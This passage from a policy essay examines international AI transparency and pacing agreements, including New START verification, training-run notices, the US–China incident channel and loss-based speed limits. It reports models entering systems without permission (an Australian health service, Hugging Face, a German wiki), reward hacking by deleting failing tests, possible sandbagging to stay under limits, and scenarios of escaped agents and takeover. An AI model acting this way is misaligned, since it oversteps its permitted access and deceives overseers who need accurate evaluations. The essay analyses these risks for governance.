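| Inspections | Whether the declared data were accurate, on up to 18 visits a year |
| Exhibitions | How to recognise a new type of weapon |
| Telemetry | Flight data from up to five missile launches a year |
| Satellites | What it could see from space, with a ban on concealment that would impede this |

The inspection figure comes from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and the telemetry figure from the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

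Inspectors under New START couldn't check every declaration, but a random sample could still reveal false ones. If 10% of a country's declarations were false and each of 18 inspections checked one at random, the inspectors would have an 85% chance of finding at least one false declaration (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications (about six a day) by early 2020, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*.

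The treaty also allowed either country to publish the total numbers of deployed warheads, missiles and bombers, but neither could publish the other's site diagrams or weapon coordinates without agreement. Citizens could therefore see whether the declared totals were within the limits, but had to rely on inspectors to check the details.

This system broke down over several years. The United States and Russia paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended inspections and data exchanges, as the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* recounts. Russia still claimed to respect the limits, but the U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) lists the inspections it had failed to allow and the notifications and data it had failed to provide. The United States became less certain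 about Russia's forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

Russia offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty ended, but without verification. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, before the United States had replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The exchange of information broke down mainly because of the war over Ukraine rather than a dispute about counting missiles. A dispute over Taiwan could end an AI agreement between the United States and China in the same way, so neither country should rely on the agreement as its only source of warning.

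### What notice of a training run would contain

A comparable agreement for AI might require notice of any training run that will use more than 10²⁶ operations. An American company plans to start one on 1 March 2027, with 200,000 chips running for 60 days. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run will use about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, so the company has to give notice. The process could work like this:

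1. On 18 January, 42 days before the start, the company sends a full notice to an office of the US government.
2. Officials check it against the company's chip purchases and power supply. If each chip and its cooling need 1.5 kilowatts, the run will draw about 300 megawatts, so it can't take place at a 50-megawatt site.
3. The US office sends a shorter notice to China and the other countries in the agreement.
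4. During the run, the company reports any large change, such as a 25% increase in compute or an unexpected dangerous ability.
5. When training ends, the company reports the compute it actually used and the results of tests it agreed to run. It does this before its staff start using the model for their work.

Different readers would need different amounts of detail:

| Information | Company's own government | Other governments | Public |
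|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Names and a 24-hour contact | Company and a government contact | Company |
| Dates | Exact | Exact | Month |
| Compute | Exact | A range, such as 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ | The same range |
| Location | Every site | Country | Country |
| Expected abilities | Forecasts with probabilities | Dangerous abilities the company will test for | Plain summary |
| Test results | Full | Main findings | Main findings, without details that help attackers |
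| Training methods | Those that officials need to judge the risk | None | None |

The forecasts would make the notice more useful than a simple announcement. If the company gave a 20% chance that the model would be able to break into a well-defended network, officials could prepare for the test result and later score the forecast against it. After a few years, they would know which companies could predict what their own models could do.

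### Where the comparison with weapons fails

Missile silos can be counted in satellite images, so a country that lied about its silos under New START risked exposure even between inspections. The images also show data centres, but not what the chips inside are doing. Without some other check, foreign governments would have to trust much of the information in a training notice.

Warheads are also easier to count than AI abilities. A limit of 1,550 warheads meant almost the same thing in 2026 as in 2011, but developers can train a more capable model with 10²⁶ operations each year as algorithms improve. Companies might also stay below a threshold of 10²⁶ operations by splitting a run of 1.8 × 10²⁶ into two runs of 0.9 × 10²⁶, with the second continuing from the first run's weights. A good rule would add up all the training that went into a model, including reinforcement learning.

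A military exercise ends, but a trained AI model remains, and its developer can improve it or connect it to new tools without another large training run. A single notice at the start would therefore miss many important changes. New START's daily notifications are a better precedent than the Vienna Document's single notice.

Notice of a military exercise reassures other countries because they learn that the movements they see have a harmless explanation, but notice of a training run may frighten them. If China learned that an American company was about to use five times as much compute as any Chinese developer, it might speed up its own work. The added risk may be small, since chip purchases and building sites already reveal much of this information, but it is a reason to give other governments a range for the compute instead of an exact figure.

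Article VIII of the New START treaty might be a better model for AI than a numerical threshold. It required a country that thought its own actions might look ambiguous to take steps to reassure the other, for example by explaining them in advance. An AI company might plan to have thousands of agents scan the internet for security flaws so that it can help repair them. A foreign government could mistake the scans for preparations for an attack. A rule based on training compute might not cover this plan, since it may not need a large training run, but a duty to explain ambiguous actions would.

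### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

By late 2026, governments had no agreement to announce training runs to each other. They did have several ways to share information or assess it together:

| Measure | Mandate | Access to company information | Frequency | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Discuss risks and benefits, and warn of incidents | Whatever each government has and chooses to share | An exchange due in November 2026; alerts when needed | Agreement in September 2026; leaders discussed AI in November |
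| *International AI Safety Report* | Assess the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI | No right of access | Yearly, with shorter updates | Second report, February 2026 |
| UN scientific panel | Assess the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, except military AI | No right of access | Yearly | First report timed for July 2026 |
| UN global dialogue | Discuss how to govern AI, except military AI | None | Yearly | First meeting scheduled for July 2026 in Geneva |
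| G7 Hiroshima framework | Publish companies' accounts of how they manage risks | What companies volunteer | Yearly updates | Company reports, first published in April 2025 |

The US–China channel is the closest of these to arms control. The two countries agreed at a Beijing summit in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argued such talks would also give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. China could learn the same about the United States, which is presumably one reason both agreed.

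On 20 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. They discussed a channel for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed at their Washington summit to set up the channel and a regular dialogue.

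The U.S. and Chinese announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differed slightly. The White House referred to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council referred to an "AI Dialogue" with an exchange "in November 2026". The White House uses "super intelligence" as Trump's preferred name for AI, so the difference is mostly one of vocabulary. But the two governments will have to warn each other about "SI incidents" and "AI incidents", so they should make sure both terms cover the same incidents.

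In mid-November, they apparently had no such list. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements left out who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify and what a government should do after receiving an alert. Bessent had said only that either side should be able to report a serious incident quickly. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

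In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health-statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records. The United States would have to report this incident to China if the channel's threshold covers any model that enters a computer system without permission, but not if it covers only threats to American or Chinese national security. Australia isn't part of the channel, so it would have to find out another way.

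An alert also has to be believable. Imagine engineers at a Chinese power company find an AI agent in their network and trace it to American servers. The US government says the agent escaped from a test by accident, but it would say the same after a deliberate attack. It could make its account more credible by giving details China can check, such as the addresses the agent is using and the exact time the company testing it will shut it down. If the activity stops at that time, China has some reason to believe the rest. Staff on both sides could practise with invented incidents so they don't have to work out the procedure during a real one.

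Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. The two governments could build that habit by starting with less sensitive subjects. They plan to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). If both used the same test for hacking ability, for instance, an American official could understand a Chinese result without seeing the model.

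Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The September agreement is still valuable because the world's two leading AI powers have accepted that they should warn each other, but it will be much more useful once they settle what the warnings should cover.

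### International scientific assessments

An incident channel helps two governments react to an emergency. Most countries have no frontier developer and no such channel, so they depend more on scientific assessments that anyone can read.

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, chairs it. The report reviews existing research and doesn't recommend particular policies, so governments that disagree about policy can more easily support it. The first full report came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two shorter updates in October and November 2025 because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report.

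In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly set up a similar body with a broader political base, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The panel's yearly report should be relevant to policy without prescribing any. The panel presents its findings to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss what to do. The General Assembly scheduled the first two dialogues for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

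The UN panel on AI can speak to countries that had little influence over earlier AI summits. But the United States voted against appointing its members, whom the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026. US opposition matters because most frontier developers are American and the panel can't require them to provide information. The panel also covers only non-military AI, although the same model can find flaws in both hospital and military software.

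Two assessments can be useful because a disagreement between them may expose errors in one. However, they aren't entirely independent, because both rely on much the same published research. If every company keeps a result secret, neither group of experts will know about it.

People often compare these assessments with those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews research for governments. Climate scientists get much of their data from public weather stations and satellites, but the most important data on frontier AI belong to a few companies. Even excellent outside experts can therefore be months behind those companies' staff. The panels that write the AI assessments could narrow the gap by publishing a list of questions they couldn't answer and naming the companies that declined to help.

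### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7 countries tried to get information directly from companies. Under the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan began in 2023, they agreed on a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. These include testing for risks, sharing information about incidents and protecting model weights from theft. In February 2025, the OECD launched a questionnaire for companies on how they follow the code, and it publishes their answers.

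The first group of about 20 organisations included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but none of the leading Chinese developers. Companies write their own answers to mostly open-ended questions, and nobody checks the answers against company records. A reader can learn, for example, which kinds of outside testing a company says it uses. The answers are easier to follow than dozens of separate policies because the same questions appear in the same order.

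Open-ended answers are still hard to compare. One company might write that it tests its models extensively, while another writes that 12 outsiders spent 300 hours trying to defeat its safeguards. The second answer is more informative, but the first company may have tested just as much. The OECD could ask both for the same figures, such as the hours of outside testing, the budget and the number of serious flaws remaining at release.

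Readers also learn little about particular models from yearly answers about procedures. A developer could truthfully describe a careful process and then train three new models before its next update. The framework would make AI development much easier to predict if companies also had to list the frontier models they expected to train and release over the following year.

### A global observatory and common standards

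In 2023, Geoff Mulgan, Thomas Malone and colleagues proposed a Global AI Observatory, inspired mainly by the IPCC. It would collect facts continuously instead of reviewing research once a year. It would keep a standard database of AI incidents and a register of the AI systems with the greatest effects on society. It would also publish data on spending and uses of AI, bring together research on its effects, and help countries that want to write laws.

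The register would help officials in countries without their own AI experts. A health ministry in Ghana could look up where else a medical model was in use and what had gone wrong there. Without the register, the ministry would have to search the news or rely on the company selling the model.

To build such a register, the observatory would need information that it has no power to demand. It could get some from governments that already collect reports from companies, but California, for example, keeps the risk summaries it receives confidential. Publishing only combined totals doesn't always protect companies' secrets. If the observatory announces that two companies used 10 units of compute in total, a company that used 4 can work out that its competitor used 6. Because there are so few frontier developers, the observatory would probably have to publish ranges, delay publication by several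 months, or combine figures from several countries.

The observatory would also need common definitions, or it would compare unlike things. The OECD usefully distinguishes an AI incident, in which AI leads to harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm. Its 2025 framework for reporting incidents has 29 criteria that countries can adapt. The takeover of a German wiki page by OpenAI's agents, which California's law would probably miss, could at least count as a hazard.

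Companies should also report incidents relative to a common measure, such as hours of agents' work. If company A reports 40 incidents in 10 million hours and company B reports 10 in 1 million hours, B's rate is two and a half times A's, even though A reported four times as many incidents. These rates are comparable only if both companies look equally hard for incidents, so each report should also state what share of the agents' work the company monitored.

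### How often to report

AI progress can make an accurate report misleading within months. At METR's estimate from November 2026, time horizons double about every 3.6 months. Over m months, they therefore grow by a factor of 2^(m/3.6). If a report gives a horizon of 27 hours, readers can expect the following by the time the next one appears:

| Time between reports | Growth between reports | Horizon when the next report appears |
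|---|---|---|
| One year | 10 times | 272 hours |
| Three months | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| One month | 1.2 times | 33 hours |

Writing and reviewing a report takes time too. If evidence collection for a yearly report ends three months before publication, the report's newest evidence is 15 months old when the next one comes out. At the same pace, horizons grow 18-fold in that time.

Monthly reports would keep readers much better informed about training runs and incidents, but they would help little with time horizons, because the measurements aren't precise enough. The top of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 was more than four times the bottom, while time horizons are expected to grow by a factor of only 1.2 in a month. A rise from one month to the next could easily be due to chance, and officials who reacted to each one would waste effort.

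New START combined a full update every six months with notifications almost every day. An AI agreement could similarly include immediate notice of serious incidents and large training runs, quarterly measurements of AI systems' abilities, and a yearly assessment of questions that take longer to answer, such as how AI affects jobs.

Developers could also be required to report whenever their best model's horizon had grown by half, instead of on fixed dates. At the current pace, they would report about every 2.1 months. If the doubling time fell to three months, they would report every 1.8 months, and if it rose to a year, every seven months. The schedule would adjust without renegotiation, but someone would have to test new models often enough to notice when a report was due.

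### Total research transparency

The AI Futures Project has proposed going much further. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China jointly regulate frontier AI and delay superintelligence until 2040. Their deal includes what the project calls total research transparency. Almost everything that an AI researcher can see becomes public, including training code, model designs and scaling curves. Outsiders can also run almost any experiment that a company's researchers can. The weights stay secret, even from the researchers, as do customer data and a small amount of other sensitive information.

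A METR employee makes the case for disclosure on the blog Planned Obsolescence, after helping to produce a report on the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to show in advance how each question related to that risk. It could ask whether any models used designs that let them think in something other than readable language, and all four companies said no. But it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. A friend of the employee compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

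Companies could also redact what they had shared. For months, only a small group inside METR could discuss all the evidence, and new considerations came up as soon as the group could talk to more people. With total research transparency, experts could look at everything from the start and discuss it with anyone, and they might find dangers nobody had thought to ask about.

Openness would also make rules easier to enforce. Several companies intend not to put too much training pressure on their models' chains of thought, but some have done so by accident. If the training code were public, researchers at competing companies could look for such mistakes, and they have both the expertise and a commercial reason to do so. Outsiders could also check whether a company had trained a model to be secretly loyal to it, which matters a great deal if governments and armies depend on that model.

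The METR employee doesn't expect companies or the US government to accept this easily, because the companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. A more limited system that relies on outside auditors is more likely, and METR is trying to develop one.

In a discussion of *Plan A* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that publishing AI research would spread dangerous knowledge. Someone might discover and publish an algorithm so efficient that a small group could build a superhuman AI on modest hardware. Keeping today's weights secret wouldn't stop people from using the published method to train their own model.

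The danger could grow even without one great discovery. With 1,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take almost eight years. If published improvements cut the compute needed for the same result by two-thirds each year, then after four years the run would need 81 times less compute, and the same chips could finish it in 36 days. The original developer's safeguards wouldn't apply to the new model.

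The commenter noted that much of AI's progress came from people sharing their ideas freely. In 2017, for instance, Google researchers published the paper *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the design behind today's language models. The commenter would therefore restrict advanced research to people with security clearances, much as the US government restricted publications on military radar. The commenter would also have American and Chinese officials work inside each other's laboratories.

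One reply in the discussion was that *Plan A* includes measures to slow the discovery of better algorithms, so such algorithms wouldn't spread at today's pace. One commenter estimated that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on having a lot of compute, which small groups lack. A member of the AI Futures Project argued that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Secrecy might also lead other governments to invest more in AI, because they would fear work they couldn't see.

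Another reply to the secrecy proposal was that sharing dangerous knowledge between only two governments could destroy the trust that their agreement depended on. If only the American and Chinese governments knew about an extremely efficient algorithm, each could secretly use it, and neither could tell whether the other had. But publishing the algorithm would allow everyone else with enough chips to use it too. The critic answered that delay is worth having anyway, because it gives people more time to find a solution.

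These replies make a good case against hiding AI research in general. They are weaker against the worry that openness could reveal one very dangerous method, because governments can ban its use but can't make people forget it. Under *Plan A*, governments decide what to forbid after they look at the research, and by then anyone may have copied it. Letting outsiders run almost any experiment raises a similar problem, since one of them could try to train a model to ignore its safeguards.

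Governments could reduce the danger by letting a large group of vetted outside experts see research immediately and publishing it perhaps 90 days later. The experts could ask governments to hold back a method that would help small groups build dangerous AI. That risk would seldom justify keeping secret what a company rewards its models for, how much it trains them or how they fail. Some of METR's present difficulties would return, because someone would again decide what others may see, but a company would no longer make that decision about its own research.

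Even if AI companies kept nothing secret, most people wouldn't read the training code, which the companies' own engineers already struggle to review. Experts would still have to find the important parts, check them and explain them in terms that legislators and voters in different countries could use.

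## Agreements on how fast AI may advance

Experts need time to examine a frontier model and explain it to everyone else. Suppose a government institute takes four months to study a model, and a developer produces a new one every two months. After a year, the institute will have studied three of the six models, and its backlog will keep growing. If the developer produced a model every four months, the institute could keep up.

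Pacing means limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, without halting development. It could make AI more comprehensible by giving people time to study each model before the next one arrives. It could also make AI more predictable. If no developer may pass a certain level of ability before June 2028, for example, legislators can plan around that date. But a limit achieves neither goal if companies can secretly ignore it, or if it applies to a measure that has little to do with what AI can do. The extra time also makes AI more comprehensible only if people use it to study the models.

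The idea of pacing AI development has so far attracted more support than any particular way of doing it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that "no one knows what that means". He expects governments to try pacing sooner or later, and worries that they will choose a flawed method if nobody has worked out a better one by then.

### Four proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face unprompted. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet. He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models couldn't yet act or deceive in ways worth studying, but that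 an extra year or two of research now could greatly reduce the risk.

In September, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators and coordination between companies and governments. Two months later, he outlined an American law that would require embedded evaluators, risk assessments and outside testing, and would restrict the use of new models to build better ones.

In the same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different kind of limit. Developers would agree not to push the loss of their models below certain levels until people could understand and monitor AI better. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, backed the idea on 30 November.

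The other two proposals rely on the United States and China. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, from July 2026, describes a deal that would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, proposed a stricter agreement, which the AI Futures Project calls Plan S.

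| | Amodei | OpenAI | Plan A | Plan S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Use of new models to improve later ones | Loss, along with other measures | AI research done at high speed by AI | Large training runs and dangerous research |
| Who decides | The US government | Developers, by agreement | The US and China, each regulating its own companies | A coalition led by the US and China |
| How others check | Embedded evaluators | Not specified | Declared data centres and public research | Chip tracking and checks on chip use |
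| What ends the limit | 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends it | A milestone in understanding and monitoring | Progress on alignment, however long it takes | Development that no longer risks catastrophe |

### Waiting periods and caps on research

The biggest question in the pacing debate is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI, according to Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement*. Amodei would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It is also delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

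A 60-day wait for a new model sets research back by less than 60 days, because researchers keep working with the older model. If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, 60 days of work with the older model would take 40 days with the new one, so the wait sets research back by 20 days.

Limiting compute could have a bigger effect. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that each company log every job its chips run, work out which jobs help make AI more capable, and publish the totals. An independent auditor would check the totals. Companies would then move chips from capabilities research to safety work and serving customers. In one illustration, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. The chips stay in use, so the company may recover some of the cost by selling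 more services.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much Amodei's measures would delay AI. The last row of this table gives Larsen and Dean's estimate for their own proposal:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days |
| Waiting 14 days after each new model | 2 weeks for AI that automates AI research, 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
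| Waiting 60 to 90 days | About 2 months for the first, 3.5 to 5 months for the second |
| Using at most 15% of compute for research on capabilities | About a year |

These estimates come from people who want a much longer slowdown, and Lifland stresses that the figures for waiting periods are very uncertain. They also assume that companies wait after every small improvement. Amodei's rule would cover only significantly more capable models, so a company could try to avoid it by making many improvements, each too small to count.

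The ranking is more convincing than the exact figures. A company that delays one pretraining run can continue all its other research, whereas one that cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 15% has less than a quarter as much compute as before for experiments of every kind.

But a percentage cap gets weaker as a company buys more chips. Google DeepMind researchers' estimates of growth in spending and in computation per dollar imply that a company's total compute rises 3.75-fold in a year. A 15% cap would then allow research compute equal to 56% of the company's original total, almost as much as it had for research before the cap. This fits Larsen and Dean's estimate of a one-year delay. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

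Some critics found Anthropic's 14-day wait absurdly short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when the only safe choice is to stop. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a dangerous level. In that case, the 14-day waits would total at most 84 days.

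Amodei and his critics disagree mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would miss out on its benefits. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei has to take this position, because only the belief that careful work and moderate caution are enough could justify Anthropic's strategy. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slower development to make the risks very small. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that the United States probably can't gain enough time alone.

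Nobody has a method known to make superintelligence safe, so any estimate of how long it will take to find one is largely a guess. This favours a limit that governments can extend, as Amodei's agency could. But nobody would know in advance when such a limit would end, which would make AI development harder to predict.

### Loss as a speed limit

Pachocki's proposal ties the pace of AI directly to how well people understand it. For example, developers might agree not to train a base model with a loss below 0.70 until their monitors could catch 99 of 100 sabotage attempts in a test. A waiting period, by contrast, ends on schedule even if understanding hasn't improved, unless an agency intervenes.

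According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Altman and Brockman wrote that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Later limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. They didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to any that didn't. OpenAI paused some of its own work in September "at a real competitive cost". This helps to explain why it now wants rules that bind its competitors too.

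Limiting loss has one clear advantage over limiting training compute: it would account for improvements in algorithms, which weaken a compute limit over time. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking in a personal capacity, made a similar point in remarks quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, but wasn't sure that perplexity was exactly the right measure.

Companies would also have to measure loss in the same way. Suppose one model divides a file into 300 tokens and has an average loss of 0.80 per token, while another divides it into 250 longer tokens and has an average loss of 0.96. Both have a total loss of 240, so they predict the file equally well, but only the first would fall below a limit of 0.90. Developers could avoid this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

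Choosing the test text is harder. OpenAI measures loss on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's German article *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* ["OpenAI wants to measure the pace of AI by perplexity"] (2026). Outsiders can't repeat the measurement without that code.

Under a limit on loss, a company also wants its model to look bad, whereas on an ordinary test it wants the model to look good and may be tempted to train it on the questions. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of an extremely capable model that scores badly because it doesn't use the letter Z.

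Suppose that one token in 100 contains a Z, and the model gives each of those tokens a probability of one in ten trillion, which is a loss of about 30. If its loss on all the other tokens is 0.70, its average is:

0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 30 ≈ 0.99

This is about the same as GPT-3.5's loss, even though the model could be far more capable than any model on sale. An evaluator who looked at the losses on individual tokens would quickly notice the trick, but companies could find subtler ones. A trusted evaluator could make cheating harder by testing every company's base models on text that none of the companies had seen.

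### Kaplan's objection

In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed Pachocki's proposal but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. The fullest account of these drawbacks outside his own article is 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设"限速牌"，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese report whose title means roughly "OpenAI proposes a speed limit for AI, and Anthropic responds".

Loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, so a loss limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also thinks that companies could make their models' losses look worse at almost no cost, without weakening the models.

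His most serious objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Developers call a set of practice tasks and its scoring system an "environment". Suppose the task in one environment is to repair a program, and the model earns a point if all the program's tests pass. If the model can edit the tests, it can earn the point by deleting the ones that fail, and training will then make this kind of cheating more likely.

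Anthropic has thousands of training environments, and says it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If a company had 5,000 environments and 1% were flawed, 50 could be rewarding bad behaviour. If the company rushed to double its environments, it might have less time to check each one. A cap meant to give people time to understand AI could therefore lead companies to use more of a training method that makes models harder to trust.

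It is uncertain how far companies could replace pretraining with reinforcement learning. If Pachocki is right that reinforcement learning mostly draws on intelligence from pretraining, its benefits might run out once the base model stopped improving. But OpenAI's progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, with little change in loss, supports Kaplan's view and suggests that a cap could leave room for years of progress.

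Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies might also spend the time under a limit looking for better ways to train models. If they could use those methods as soon as the limit ended, AI might advance suddenly. Google DeepMind researchers estimated tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. At that rate, the first training run after a one-year limit could use ten times as much effective compute as the last one before it. Raising the limit in several small, pre-announced steps would be safer than removing it all at once.

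A cap could therefore make AI's abilities harder to predict, even as it made loss very easy to predict. Forecasters using Ivanov's figures for open-weight models might expect a cap to slow progress on Epoch AI's index from about 13 points a year to 7, if other research continued unchanged. But if companies moved chips and staff from pretraining to reinforcement learning, progress might return to 13 points a year or go higher. Officials who watched only the loss would see it stay flat and might think AI had stopped improving.

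These are good objections to a limit on loss alone. Pachocki proposed combining loss with other measurements, and Larsen and colleagues conclude that even a simple cap for a few months would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing AI.

Kaplan is open to working with competitors on shared measures. He suggests also tracking a finished model's overall abilities, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last two directly affect whether people can understand AI and predict how fast it will improve. But they are harder than loss to measure consistently across companies, and a company could also train its model to do badly on those tests to stay below a limit.

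### Plan A and Plan S

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would ban the rapid acceleration that could follow if AI took over AI research. AI would keep improving, but closer to its historical pace, until the mid-2030s, when it could outperform top human experts. Development would then pause while researchers used these systems to work on alignment. Daniel Kokotajlo explains the plan in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from July 2026. He is sure three months wouldn't be enough to solve alignment and isn't sure even a decade would be, so the pause could continue indefinitely.

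Plan A would also make almost all research public, so no company could use secret research to build a huge lead, and several companies in different countries would reach similar levels of ability.

But slower progress in AI wouldn't necessarily make life predictable. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Kokotajlo says the social effects are hard to predict. Even if a government knew roughly what the next model could do, it might have little idea what its citizens would be doing five years later.

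A long slowdown also creates a danger if the agreement suddenly collapses. Countries would have kept building data centres, so they could then race with 10 or even 100 times as much compute as before the agreement. Plan A would give each country a way to destroy the data centres its rival had built since the deal. One method is a remote kill switch. Another is to build the data centres in third countries, where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. For example, the United States could build in Mongolia and China could build in Canada.

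A kill switch would make cheating less attractive, because neither country could keep its new compute after breaking a deal to slow AI development. However, a false alarm could lead one country to destroy computing services that hospitals and banks use, along with its rival's AI research. Criminals would also have a strong incentive to steal access to the switch. Governments would have to trust it enough to install it in some of their most valuable infrastructure, which could be harder than agreeing to the slowdown.

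Plan S would stop dangerous advances altogether, but let people keep using today's safe AI. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. It would also ban dangerous AI research, because better algorithms could otherwise make small training runs as dangerous as large ones.

AI's abilities would be easier to predict under Plan S than under any other proposal, as long as everyone obeyed it. The plan's effect on comprehension is less straightforward, because a study of why a training method works could help people both understand models and build more capable ones. If officials banned too many such studies, people would have plenty of time to understand AI but fewer ways to do so.

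### Checking data centres and chips

The United States and China wouldn't slow down on trust alone, so both Plan A and Plan S depend on verification. Inspectors would need to know where the chips are and what they are being used for.

Inspectors could start at the factories, because only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. Each chip would get a serial number and an entry in a register, and each large data centre would declare which chips it had. If a factory had shipped a million chips and data centres had declared 960,000, inspectors would know to look for the other 40,000.

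They could also check where a chip is without visiting it. A server sends the chip a coded message that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 500 kilometres away. The Chip Security Act, one of three bills that Mowshowitz lists among Amodei's policy requests, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips that American companies export.

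The AI Futures Project estimates that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. It estimates that the verification hardware would initially cost less than $10 billion, and thinks that verification would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion data centre. Nobody has tried such a system on this scale.

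Even 1% of the world's compute could be a lot to leave outside the declared data centres. If the world had 50 million AI chips, that would be 500,000 chips. A group that secretly gathered a tenth of those, or 50,000, could carry out about 10²⁶ operations in 60 days, assuming 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per chip every second. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, it would need about 75 megawatts, which is much easier to hide than the gigawatts that the largest data centres use.

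The AI Futures Project responds that a secret project on smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the public ones. This is plausible while the public projects are still advancing, because they would have far more chips and could share their discoveries. The argument is weaker during Plan A's long pause, when even a slow secret project could catch up. Plan S would have this problem from the beginning.

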